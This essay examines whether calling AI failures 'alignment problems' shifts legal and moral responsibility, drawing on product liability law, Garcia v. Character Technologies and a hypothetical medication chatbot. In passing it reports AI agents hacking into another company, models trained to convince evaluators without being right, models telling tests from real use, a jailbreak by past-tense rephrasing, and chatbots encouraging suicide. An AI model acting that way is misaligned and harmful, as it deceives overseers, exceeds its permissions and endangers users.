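# Does labelling AI failures as alignment problems shift legal and moral responsibility?

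## What is an alignment problem, what is a product defect, and what would it mean for responsibility to shift?

The alignment problem is the unsolved research question of how to make AI models reliably pursue what their makers and users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned people to make certain that a machine's purpose was the one they wanted. More recently, people have also begun to describe single events in terms of alignment. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the testing organisation METR called the episode a "misalignment incident".

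A harmful event gets the alignment label when someone describes it as an instance of the alignment problem. Other descriptions usually compete with this one. The model's maker could call the same event a product defect, a case of misuse, or a faulty set-up by the business that installed the model, and each description directs attention to a different party. The parties are usually the developer, who trains the model, the deployer, who puts it to work in a service, and the user. One company is often both developer and deployer.

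Critics suspect that calling a failure an alignment problem draws attention away from the companies that build and sell the models. To test this, we need to know something about how models acquire their behaviour, because the label depends on a claim about what those companies can and cannot control.

### How a model gets its behaviour

In conventional software, programmers write the instructions. When the program misbehaves, someone can in principle find the faulty line and correct it.

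A language model has no such line. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations whose results depend on numbers called parameters. A model can have billions or trillions of parameters, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance. So they start with random values, feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and train it on a simple objective, typically predicting the next word. Each time the model makes a wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters. After weeks or months of training, the model can write fluently, but nobody has written down a rule for how it does so.

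Developers then run a second stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, describes the main methods. In one, people judge the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer and penalises the kind they dislike. In another, a computer checks the answers, as in mathematics or programming, and training rewards the correct ones. Finally, the developer or deployer adds other software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or replies.

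Companies therefore choose the data, the objective, the instructions to the human judges, the filters and the release date, but they don't write the procedure that produces a given answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the strategies that models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

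A developer can't list a model's behaviour before selling it by reading the parameters, because what the model has learned is spread across huge numbers of them and the available techniques for interpreting them are unreliable. Engineers in older safety-critical industries must often meet a numerical threshold for reliability. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that sort about specific harmful behaviours.

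That leaves testing, which can cover only a sample of the questions that millions of people will ask. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. In another study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including endorsing false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust.

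A company that studies its conversation logs may be able to predict quite accurately how often its model will give a dangerous reply, without knowing which conversation will produce the next one or why. Insurers can similarly estimate how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. Much of the legal argument about alignment depends on whether a company claims that it did not know how often its model would fail, or only that it did not know when or why a particular failure would occur.

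### Misaligned, unsolved, defective

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the literature contains many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend. But scientists can't yet say what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much current research uses a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

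Misalignment is the corresponding failure, in which a model's behaviour or goals depart from what its makers or users intended. Sometimes this happens because the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. In other cases, the model learns the wrong behaviour from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

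Labelling a failure an alignment problem tends to conflate misalignment, which is a condition of a particular model, with the alignment problem, which is a gap in human knowledge. A model can be misaligned for a mundane reason that a competent team would have caught quickly, and in that case the failure has nothing to do with the state of the science. To show that a harmful event resulted from the unsolved problem, a company would have to show that nobody knew how to prevent it, in addition to showing that nobody wanted it.

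It is also unclear whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Großmann adds that even one person's intention might mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result the person would have endorsed if asked. With so many options, almost any harm can look "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation that no evidence could refute. He gives the example of an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, the system did what people wanted. If Transformers later caused grave social harm, a test based purely on hindsight would classify the system as misaligned.

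He proposes specifying the alignment target before looking at the outcome. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on his much more contestable thesis that alignment is unsolvable. Harm alone doesn't show whether a system is misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never cause any.

A product defect is a legal category. American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a non-binding 1998 treatise that summarises the law. Under the Restatement, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes to people or property (CALI, *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*). A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of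 a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is a fault in the intended design itself, which a claimant usually shows by pointing to a feasible safer design. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective.

European law uses a single, broader definition. Under the new Product Liability Directive, as summarised by the European Parliament, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. The damage the directive covers includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

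In both American and European law, an injury does not by itself prove that a product was defective, because products that work as they should can still hurt people. The Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car with no apparent defect.

One event can still be misalignment, an instance of the alignment problem and the result of a product defect. To use the finding about warmth, suppose a developer tunes a chatbot to sound caring, and it tells a user that his chest pain is nothing to worry about. He stays at home and suffers lasting heart damage. Neither the developer nor the user wanted that reply, so the behaviour was misaligned. If no one knows how to train for warmth without losing some accuracy, the event is also an instance of the alignment problem. The chatbot may also be defective, because the developer could have sold the version that sounded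 less caring, or because the public may expect better from a product that discusses chest pain.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), a paper on the legal status of AI, goes further and nearly merges the two. It argues that identifying and mitigating a design defect in an AI system may be impossible, and that this is in effect the alignment problem as seen from liability law. This equates them too closely, because a feasible safer design need not change the model's internals. It could be a filter, a narrower range of permitted topics, or a rule that passes certain conversations to a nurse.

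### Paying, being at fault, and having to explain

"Responsibility" can mean legal liability, moral blame or answerability, which usually apply to the same party. Legal liability determines who must pay, and moral blame concerns who did wrong. Answerability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right, and a company can have that duty even if it owes no money and has done nothing morally wrong.

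In ordinary life, a company can be legally responsible for harm without being morally responsible, and the reverse. The bottler in Sharkey's example may have to pay for the injury even though every worker in the plant was careful. Another company may behave disgracefully and owe nothing, because the victim can't prove what caused the loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected the developers to pay more.

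Under current tort law, the law of civil wrongs, an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate anyone. Either a human being or company is liable, or the victim bears the loss. But people can blame things that are not legal persons, and they do blame machines. Some philosophers argue that certain harms leave a "responsibility gap", where it would be unfair to blame any person.

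Answerability can affect liability. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, proposes that missing or selectively kept logs should count as evidence of a design defect, and could shift the burden of proof to whoever was best placed to preserve them. On that view, a court has a reason to hold a company liable if the company can't explain what its system did.

Most of the legal argument concerns two standards: negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and strict liability, which does not. Strict liability developed in American product law in the mid-twentieth century, as mass production replaced handicrafts. According to Sharkey, courts reasoned that the manufacturer is in the best position to test products and track accidents, that it can spread the losses through insurance or prices, and that an injured customer can hardly find out what went wrong on the assembly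 line. The manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care, but the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For faulty designs and missing warnings, most American courts now use tests closer to negligence.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the harm, that the breach and the harm were closely enough connected, and that there was real damage. When Nguyen and colleagues trained members of the public to act as jurors, they simplified much of this into questions about whether the party lacked care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. A jury is supposed to judge a decision by what the defendant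 could have known when making it, so a bad outcome does not by itself make the decision careless.

### How a label could make a difference

Competing descriptions of the same accident are not new. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a study of how existing law copes with new technology, recounts the litigation over a driver who died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, steered into a highway barrier. The plaintiffs attributed the crash to a design defect, while Tesla attributed it to misuse by an inattentive driver.

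A label shifts responsibility only if changing the description of an event, while the facts stay the same, changes who pays, takes the blame or has to explain. If a court excuses a developer because no existing technique could have prevented the harm, the excuse rests on the missing technique, and the developer would have had it without using the word "alignment". Critics of the label often blur the difference between the effect of the label and the effect of the facts, and so do some of the companies' defenders.

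A label could move a case into another legal category. Strict liability applies to products, and courts have traditionally not extended it to services that depend on human judgement, such as those of physicians, accountants and architects. The more a company describes a model as exercising its own judgement, the less the model sounds like a product. Sharkey argues that courts should still treat AI as a product because of the scale on which it can do harm. *Acting with AI* argues that ordinary product rules should govern an AI system that works as a bounded tool, but that a system that plans at length on its own may resemble an independent contractor, who is hired to reach a result by methods of his own choosing. In one of the paper's cases, that resemblance leads to liability for the developer. A change of category therefore changes what the victim has to prove, but it doesn't automatically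 favour the company.

The label could also affect what judges and juries consider foreseeable or preventable. A company that calls a failure an alignment problem admits that the danger was well known in the field, which makes it hard to claim surprise, but it also asserts that nobody has a solution. Bengio and colleagues report uncertainty about how existing liability law will cope, partly because harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and partly because so many parties contribute to the result. The company may encourage the court to look no further than the lack of a solution, while the victim's lawyer will ask what the company could have done without one.

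The label may also affect people who have no legal test to apply, or who don't quite follow the one they have. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36 per cent of 199 American participants assigned some fault to the AI system itself. When the researchers told them that a machine can't bear legal fault, the blame often moved to the user or the victim instead of going wholly to the deployer. The experiment changed who could be blamed, not how a company had described the failure, so it shows that blame can shift but not that the word "alignment" shifts it. Legislators may be influenced in a similar way. One who hears of an unsolved scientific problem may vote for research money, while one who hears of a defective product may seek recall powers.

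### The medication chatbot

To compare the answers, suppose a company runs a chatbot that talks to people about their medication. It holds 10 million conversations a year and gives dangerous encouragement in 1 of every 100,000, or 100 a year. One in ten of those causes an injury, so there are 10 injuries a year, each costing $200,000. A known filter would prevent three quarters of the injuries and would cost $1 million a year. Nobody knows how to prevent the rest.

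## Why do critics say that the label lets companies off?

Critics of the alignment label worry that the company behind the medication chatbot will describe all ten injuries the chatbot causes each year as alignment failures, even though the known filter would prevent seven or eight of them. They also worry that courts, reporters and legislators will accept this description.

### A new box for a new technology

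Tom Slee's essay *The Alignment Mistake*, last updated in November 2025 and marked "under construction", attacks the term most directly. It starts from a talk by the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who described the law as putting things in boxes. Houses go in one box and attract heavy property taxes, while boats go in another and mostly don't. When a houseboat turns up, lawyers can argue about which box it belongs in, someone can create a new box, or a higher authority can redesign all the boxes. According to Brennan-Marquez, the technology industry always argues for a new box, which is almost always a bad idea. The new box appeals to the industry because centuries of precedent apply only to the old ones.

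Slee thinks "alignment" is the latest new box, and his best example of an earlier one is "content". Countries had separate rules for journalism, pornography, advertising to children and what a doctor tells a patient. Social media platforms carried all of these and called them all content. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the United States, a platform does not count as the publisher of what other people post, which freed platforms from many of the old rules. Uber similarly argued that its drivers were not doing ordinary work, and Airbnb argued that its hosts were "sharing". Legislators gave these companies room to innovate, which Slee says became a method of "liability laundering". He traces this to the separation between a company and the technology it develops, but the essay breaks off before he explains how it would work for AI.

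Slee's argument has a serious gap. Section 230 protects platforms because Congress wrote the protection into a statute, and Slee names no statute or ruling that gives "alignment" a comparable effect. In the sentence he quotes from its website, OpenAI describes a research aim and doesn't ask for an exemption. The history he recounts is a good reason to watch for such a request, but it doesn't show that anyone has made one.

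### Bugs as bad weather

An argument that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made in 1996 better explains how a word could weaken responsibility without any change in the law. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revised the argument for machine learning.

Nissenbaum argues that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and that computers make both the cause and the fault harder to establish. Many people work on a system, so no one person seems to be the cause. People also blame the computer itself. Software companies claim strong ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. Programmers treat errors as "bugs", which everyone expects and nobody can entirely avoid.

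The point about bugs applies most closely to the alignment label. If bugs are "natural hazards of any substantial system", an injury caused by one looks like storm damage, which is unfortunate but which nobody has to answer for.

What counts as inevitable can change, however. Cooper and colleagues note that better debugging tools can turn an error that everyone used to excuse into evidence of sloppy work. They also concede that machine learning has had the opposite effect, so that more errors now count as inevitable. In 1996, calling an error a bug may have been just an excuse, but a trained model relies on statistical patterns, and some of its errors do seem inherent. Engineers even distrust a model that scores 100 per cent in testing, because it is probably fitted too closely to its training data and will do badly on new cases.

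Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. If a clinic uses it on 1,000 patients and it gets 60 of them wrong, the developer can reply that this is the error rate it promised. If the system gets 90 wrong, the developer can call the extra 30 errors a bug. They point out that a company could switch between the two excuses indefinitely, offering one whenever somebody rejects the other. They answer that the error rate results from human decisions and is not a fixed property of the machine. The same is true of the medication chatbot. If it gives one dangerous reply in 100,000, the number of people injured depends on whether the company installs the filter.

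*Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies similar reasoning to companies that defend themselves by saying their model learned something they never programmed. It argues that "complexity does not grant absolution", because the business that deploys a model usually controls its goals, safeguards and monitoring, and how problems reach a human.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a real company that defended itself by citing a technical limit. Northpointe sold a tool that scored criminal defendants by risk, and journalists reported that the scores were racially biased. The company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one under which its tool showed no bias. This is probably the nearest precedent for the alignment label, because the definitions really are incompatible. But that incompatibility didn't determine which definition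 Northpointe should have used, or whether courts should have had the tool.

Other critics are more concerned with how people talk about AI's powers. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) observe that people often claim superhuman accuracy for systems whose results they cannot explain. They call the outcome "Power without Responsibility" in their subtitle. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, coined the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming technology for decisions that people make. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, she contrasted the frightening sentence "AI did X" with "you built a thing that was broken and flawed". She also said, in Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Dr. Rumman Chowdhury Discusses*, that she hears humanising language about models more from Anthropic, the "quote unquote good guys", than from OpenAI. Such language often accompanies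 the alignment label, but an engineer can call a model misaligned without implying that it has feelings or deserves blame.

### Systems that simply don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, object that talk of alignment gives the industry too much credit. In their view, people who worry about giving AI the wrong objective assume that the industry can make a system carry out any clearly stated objective. They searched a public database of more than 800 AI controversies and picked out 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had reportedly failed. Some of the systems they discuss were built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a person's face. In other cases, the engineers did poor work, the system broke down in real use, or the seller exaggerated what it could do.

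Many of these failures were mundane. No theory of machine values is needed to explain what went wrong when Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its makers had to throw out two thirds of their records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, and they built the formula from the rest. When people's allowances suddenly fell, a civil liberties group asked how the state had calculated them and learned that the method was a trade secret.

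A Nest Labs smoke and carbon monoxide detector recalled in 2014 is more like the medication chatbot. Owners could silence the alarm with a wave of the hand, but the company found in testing that they might also do so by accident. Raji and colleagues accept that no sensor can recognise a wave with complete accuracy. They say the detector was dangerous because it had no failsafe against accidental silencing. The device had both an unsolved technical problem and an ordinary defect, and the company could deal with the defect without solving the technical problem.

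This approach has a practical advantage because the law already has tools for products that don't work. "Where AI doesn't work," Raji and colleagues write, "suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find." In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can ban or recall products that injure people, and buyers can sue for breach of warranty.

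Their account of alignment was too narrow even in 2022, because alignment researchers also study systems that fail to learn the objective their makers set, like the agent that kept going to the coin's old location. It is also out of date, because they called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", but OpenAI's agents have since hacked into another company, which is hard to describe as a failure to function.

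Their point about ordinary failures has held up better, and safety researchers have adopted it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, lists "product functionality issues" among the risks of AI and reprints Raji's classification of failures. This is some evidence against the idea that talking about alignment stops people from talking about AI systems as products.

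### "Vulnerability" or "product defect"?

Many of these critics want to change the word, and a senior official has already tried this in software security. "Vulnerability" is the security term for a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In August 2024 Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told an audience of hackers that the term "really diffuses responsibility" and that people should say "product defects" instead, according to IT Brew's *Relying on market forces won’t solve cybersecurity crises* (2024). She made the same demand at another conference that September, as heise online's *US cybersecurity authority* reported. SANS's *NewsBites* (2024) reports that she told that conference the country has "a software quality problem", not a cybersecurity problem.

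She complained that people talk about the villains who break in and the victims who failed to protect themselves, but forget the vendor who sold the flawed program. She attributed the flaws to economic incentives. Customers can't tell whether software is secure by looking at it, so vendors gain little from making it secure and compete on speed and features. Standard contracts then make the customer bear the entire risk.

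Her own agency, CISA, had been more cautious. When it launched a series of alerts about avoidable flaws, it kept the word "vulnerability" and said it did not aim to "cast blame on specific vendors". Five months after the Las Vegas talk, CISA and FBI (2025) updated their guidance on bad security practices, which still refers to "Known Exploited Vulnerabilities".

Hundreds of vendors signed a pledge to design safer software, but it was voluntary. By May 2026 Easterly had left the agency, and in The Long Game's *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software* (2026) she lamented that the United States had never created a liability regime for software, as it had for cars and medical devices. She said people still treated flaws like "an act of God or a weather event". Nissenbaum had made almost exactly the same complaint thirty years earlier. Easterly herself repeatedly called the flaws vulnerabilities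 in the same interview.

The wording may still make a difference. Even Easterly's own agency didn't adopt the new term, so nobody found out what effect it would have had. But the episode suggests that the word was not the main obstacle. CISA relied on voluntary agreements instead of regulations and fines, and a contract that puts the risk on the customer protects the vendor whichever word people use.

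### Is the word really an excuse?

People who talk about alignment can point out that the term became well known as a warning. Slee's own essay includes one such warning, from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. When he left Google, Hinton said that people needed some way to make sure that machines smarter than us would do things that benefit us. He called this the alignment problem and said he wished he had a simple solution. He wasn't making excuses for Google. Still, companies can borrow a term from people who meant something else by it, just as Northpointe used mathematics of fairness that it hadn't invented.

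Whether the label lets a company off also depends on what the company would have said otherwise. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that blaming irresponsible users distracts from concrete failings, such as the lack of an effective age check at Replika, a companion chatbot. Compared with "misuse", "misalignment" is quite a damaging admission, because it places the fault in the model. The critics have a stronger case when a company says "misalignment" instead of admitting that it left out a filter.

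The word "defect" can mislead too. In everyday speech, a defect is something the manufacturer can repair, so people may expect a patch to fix a fault that the developer can't locate. Conventional software can have such faults as well. *Defects are not the fault of programmers*, a newsletter essay, notes that some of the worst bugs come from components that are each correct but interact dangerously. Raji and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can guarantee that software of any real complexity is free of bugs, which makes it hard to say how much testing is enough. But they argue that the failures they have in mind are much more basic, and that nobody should have released those systems. The worry about patches also has limited force in court, where a safer design can be as simple as an added filter.

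Blunter words may also make people less candid. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, wanted programmers to say "error" instead of "bug", because "error" puts the blame on the person who made it. Wyatt (2013) quoted the passage on a programmers' mailing list, in *Everyone who writes safety critical software should read this*, and another member, Walter Bright, objected that a culture of blame also creates "a culture of denial of problems". AI developers publish many of their models' known faults in reports called system cards, and they might list fewer if each one counted as an admitted defect.

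Finally, even if nobody can prevent a harm, it may still be right to make someone pay for it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that the danger of misaligned AI is a reason for strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Cooper and colleagues also favour strict liability where so many people contribute to a harm that blame is hard to assign, because it moves the "bad luck" from the victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Under strict liability, the chatbot company would have to pay for all ten injuries, even if it proved that two or three of them were unpreventable.

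Research on an unsolved problem can also raise the standard that companies have to meet. Cooper and colleagues give the example of algorithmic fairness. Many computer scientists developed training methods to counteract discriminatory results, when they could have dismissed those results as bugs or as the unavoidable product of biased historical data. They also came to expect more of the people who build models. Alignment research could do the same, since each technique that works leaves companies with fewer failures they can call unpreventable. But research in the same field can also give companies better excuses, as fairness research did when it supplied Northpointe with its defence.

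### Would another word have changed anything?

Suppose two companies run identical medication chatbots. Each chatbot lacks the same filter and leads to ten injuries a year. One company says it ran into the alignment problem, and the other says it sold a chatbot without a filter. Since the companies differ only in how they describe the failure, the critics are right about the label only if the first company pays less, attracts less blame or faces fewer questions than the second.

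Raji and colleagues come closest to such a claim when they say that regulators can deal more easily with AI that people see as broken. But they base this on agencies' powers, and they don't compare how an agency responds to two descriptions of the same failure. Better evidence would be a court ruling that depends on the description, or an experiment in which people read differently worded accounts of the same accident. The critics also need to show that the difference favours the company, since a public admission that the danger was well known could just as easily help the injured patients.

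## Is a misaligned model a defective product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, so a company sued over its chatbot can try to defeat the strict liability claims early by arguing that it sells a service.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies tried this in the leading American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Users of its app, Character A.I., chat with imitation celebrities, fictional figures and characters they invent. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case, so it had to take her account of the facts as true.

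By that account, Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it a few days later and told the character he could come home to her right away. The reply urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

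Florida bases its strict liability for defective "products" on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a treatise that never defines the word and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. When a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, a court held that the harm came from the game's ideas. But when someone hit by a Lyft driver sued, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claimant blamed it for distracting the driver, not for anything it expressed.

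Some of Garcia's allegations concerned the app's content, namely the sexual conversations and what the characters wrote about suicide. Others concerned its design. She alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". On 21 May 2025 she ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

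The way a claimant describes a failure can decide whether strict liability applies. Suppose the medication chatbot encourages a patient to double his dose. His lawyer could object to what the chatbot told him, which is a complaint about words, or to the company's decision to leave out a known filter, which is a complaint about a design choice. "Misaligned" usually describes the model's behaviour, which for a chatbot consists of words, so a claimant who adopts the company's label may weaken their case before the question of defects even arises.

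*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the judge's distinction "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The post argues that intangible things should never count as products, and that an app's design is itself expression protected by the First Amendment. It also argues that the government can't require age checks online, so lacking them can't make an app defective. That last argument is now too broad, since the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in June 2025 that requires pornographic websites to check ages. The objection to the judge's distinction is somewhat persuasive for the medication filter, which is defined by the sentences it blocks. But the judge in Garcia treated the inability to exclude indecent content as a design issue, and the missing medication filter is very similar.

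The court also let the product claims against Google go ahead. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, point to the allegations that Google contributed technology to the app, helped integrate its models and supplied essential infrastructure, which would make it a component manufacturer. A post on Eric Goldman's blog warns that this could make any developer strictly liable for what other businesses build on its model. Google was alleged to have done more than supply a model, but developers can no longer assume that only the deployer will face a product claim.

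The judge in Garcia's case said only that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, the National Law Review reported, and the parties settled in January 2026, before trial. The case shows that a product claim against a chatbot company can survive a motion to dismiss, but no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

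### The cases since

The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is too broad for Garcia, a ruling by a single trial court. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, more modestly treats Garcia as an extension of the litigation over social media addiction. A federal court in California is handling more than 2,200 of those cases. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, that court decides whether a feature is a product by how it functions, not by whether it is tangible.

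As of December 2026, no later ruling appears to have followed or rejected Garcia on whether a chatbot is a product. The main test will probably be in San Francisco Superior Court, where a judge has grouped about a dozen suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Despite that heading, ChatGPT's status is still disputed, because OpenAI describes it in its filings as a "software based service". The National Law Review comments that this description will be dispositive if the court accepts it. The strict liability claims would then fail, but claimants can also sue for negligence over a service.

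Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project helped bring seven suits against OpenAI, calls ChatGPT "a product designed by people" (quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). Google sides with OpenAI. In May 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability (Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

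Neither side can rely on existing California law. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes courts as still undecided on whether social media features are products. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design, but negligence doesn't require a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is also unclear whether strict liability will apply to language models, since courts have usually treated software as a service.

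Two recent suits closely resemble the medication chatbot case. The parents of a 19-year-old student allege that ChatGPT advised him to take a fatal combination of drugs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by other parents, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Both families accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. That accusation is hard to reconcile with a product claim, because a doctor's advice is a standard example of a service. The student's parents also plead strict liability, and American claimants may plead inconsistent alternatives. But portraying the chatbot as a bad doctor helps OpenAI argue that it provides a service.

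### What makes a product defective

If a court accepts that the chatbot is a product, the claimant still has to show a defect. Herbosch (2025) stresses in *Liability for AI Agents* that no test of defectiveness requires a product to be perfect. Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the fact that a safer design was feasible proves a defect only if the product was "not reasonably safe" without it. The same condition applies to a missing warning.

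Under the newer Restatement, only the rule on manufacturing defects imposes truly strict liability. Some writers still assume that once AI counts as a product, its makers will be strictly liable for whatever it does. Herbosch traces this assumption to the older Restatement, which didn't require claimants to show a safer design.

Courts use two tests for a defective design, sometimes together. The risk-utility test compares the danger that an alternative design would have removed with that design's drawbacks, including expense and any loss of usefulness. The alternative could be a model with different training data, an interface that makes human supervision easier, or even a product without AI, though that may not be a reasonable substitute if it lacks AI's special advantages. This test can be hard for claimants to meet. The victim of a self-driving car crash may have to show that the developer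 should have anticipated and tested for that particular situation, among countless others. A patient harmed by a conversation with a model has an easier task if she can point to a general filter as the alternative design, because she doesn't need to show that anyone could have predicted that conversation.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. This is closer to the European directive's definition of a defect. The test is simpler to state, but it's hard to know what people reasonably expect of a technology widely known to make mistakes. Herbosch notes that developers can shape those expectations through information and warnings.

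The alignment label could therefore help a company by lowering expectations. If people hear often enough that all models are misaligned and that nobody can fix them, they may come to expect less, and a jury may find that the chatbot was as safe as anyone could have expected. But a company that advertises a chatbot for questions about medication invites patients to rely on it, and a general remark about the state of the science doesn't help them identify which answers to distrust. An admission in a technical report would also be a weak warning, because warnings generally have to reach the people who use the product or supervise its use. In Garcia, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and the District Court for the Middle District of Florida let that claim proceed too.

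### Turning the label against the developer

The definition of a manufacturing defect also gives injured people an argument against companies that use the term "misaligned". A product has such a defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care. A misaligned model departs from what its makers intended. If that is the same kind of departure, a company that calls its own model misaligned has admitted that it is defective.

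Companies' own statements could support this argument. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google writes that its Gemini model "is designed to not encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm", and that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". If a jury found that Gemini had encouraged someone to harm himself, his family could argue that the model had departed from the design Google described. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much longer documents about how their models should behave, and a claimant could present one of those as the intended design.

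However, a behaviour specification differs from the design of a bottle. A bottler's drawing specifies the thickness of the glass, so an inspector can measure a bottle to check whether the factory followed the drawing. A behaviour specification describes the result the developer wants without saying which parameters would produce it. If a car is built exactly to its drawings but its brakes are too weak for its weight, lawyers would call that a design defect, even though the maker intended the car to stop. Because every manufacturer wants its products to be safe, treating the intended result as the intended design would turn nearly every design defect into a manufacturing defect, and claimants would never have to show that a safer design existed. Courts are unlikely to erase the distinction in this way.

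The argument may be stronger in states whose statutes define defects in their own terms. Ohio's statute treats a product as defective in manufacture if it deviated materially from the maker's "design specifications, formula, or performance standards". A published rule that the model must never suggest exceeding a prescribed dose could well be a performance standard, though a vague promise that the model will be helpful and harmless hardly is.

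Claimants already allege manufacturing defects in chatbots. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of her made with its Grok chatbot. Her claims include both a manufacturing defect and a design defect, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). The ABA Journal reports that another suit over Grok's images also alleges both. These pleadings are weak evidence that the theory works, because lawyers routinely plead every category that might apply.

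The developer's best reply is that every copy of a model is identical. The exploding Coca-Cola bottle had a fracture that the other bottles on the line didn't have. The medication chatbot gives its one dangerous reply using the same parameters as in the other 99,999 conversations. The outcome differs because patients type different things and because the model's output is partly random. Any fault in the parameters is therefore in every copy, and since the copies are meant to be identical, it is a design fault.

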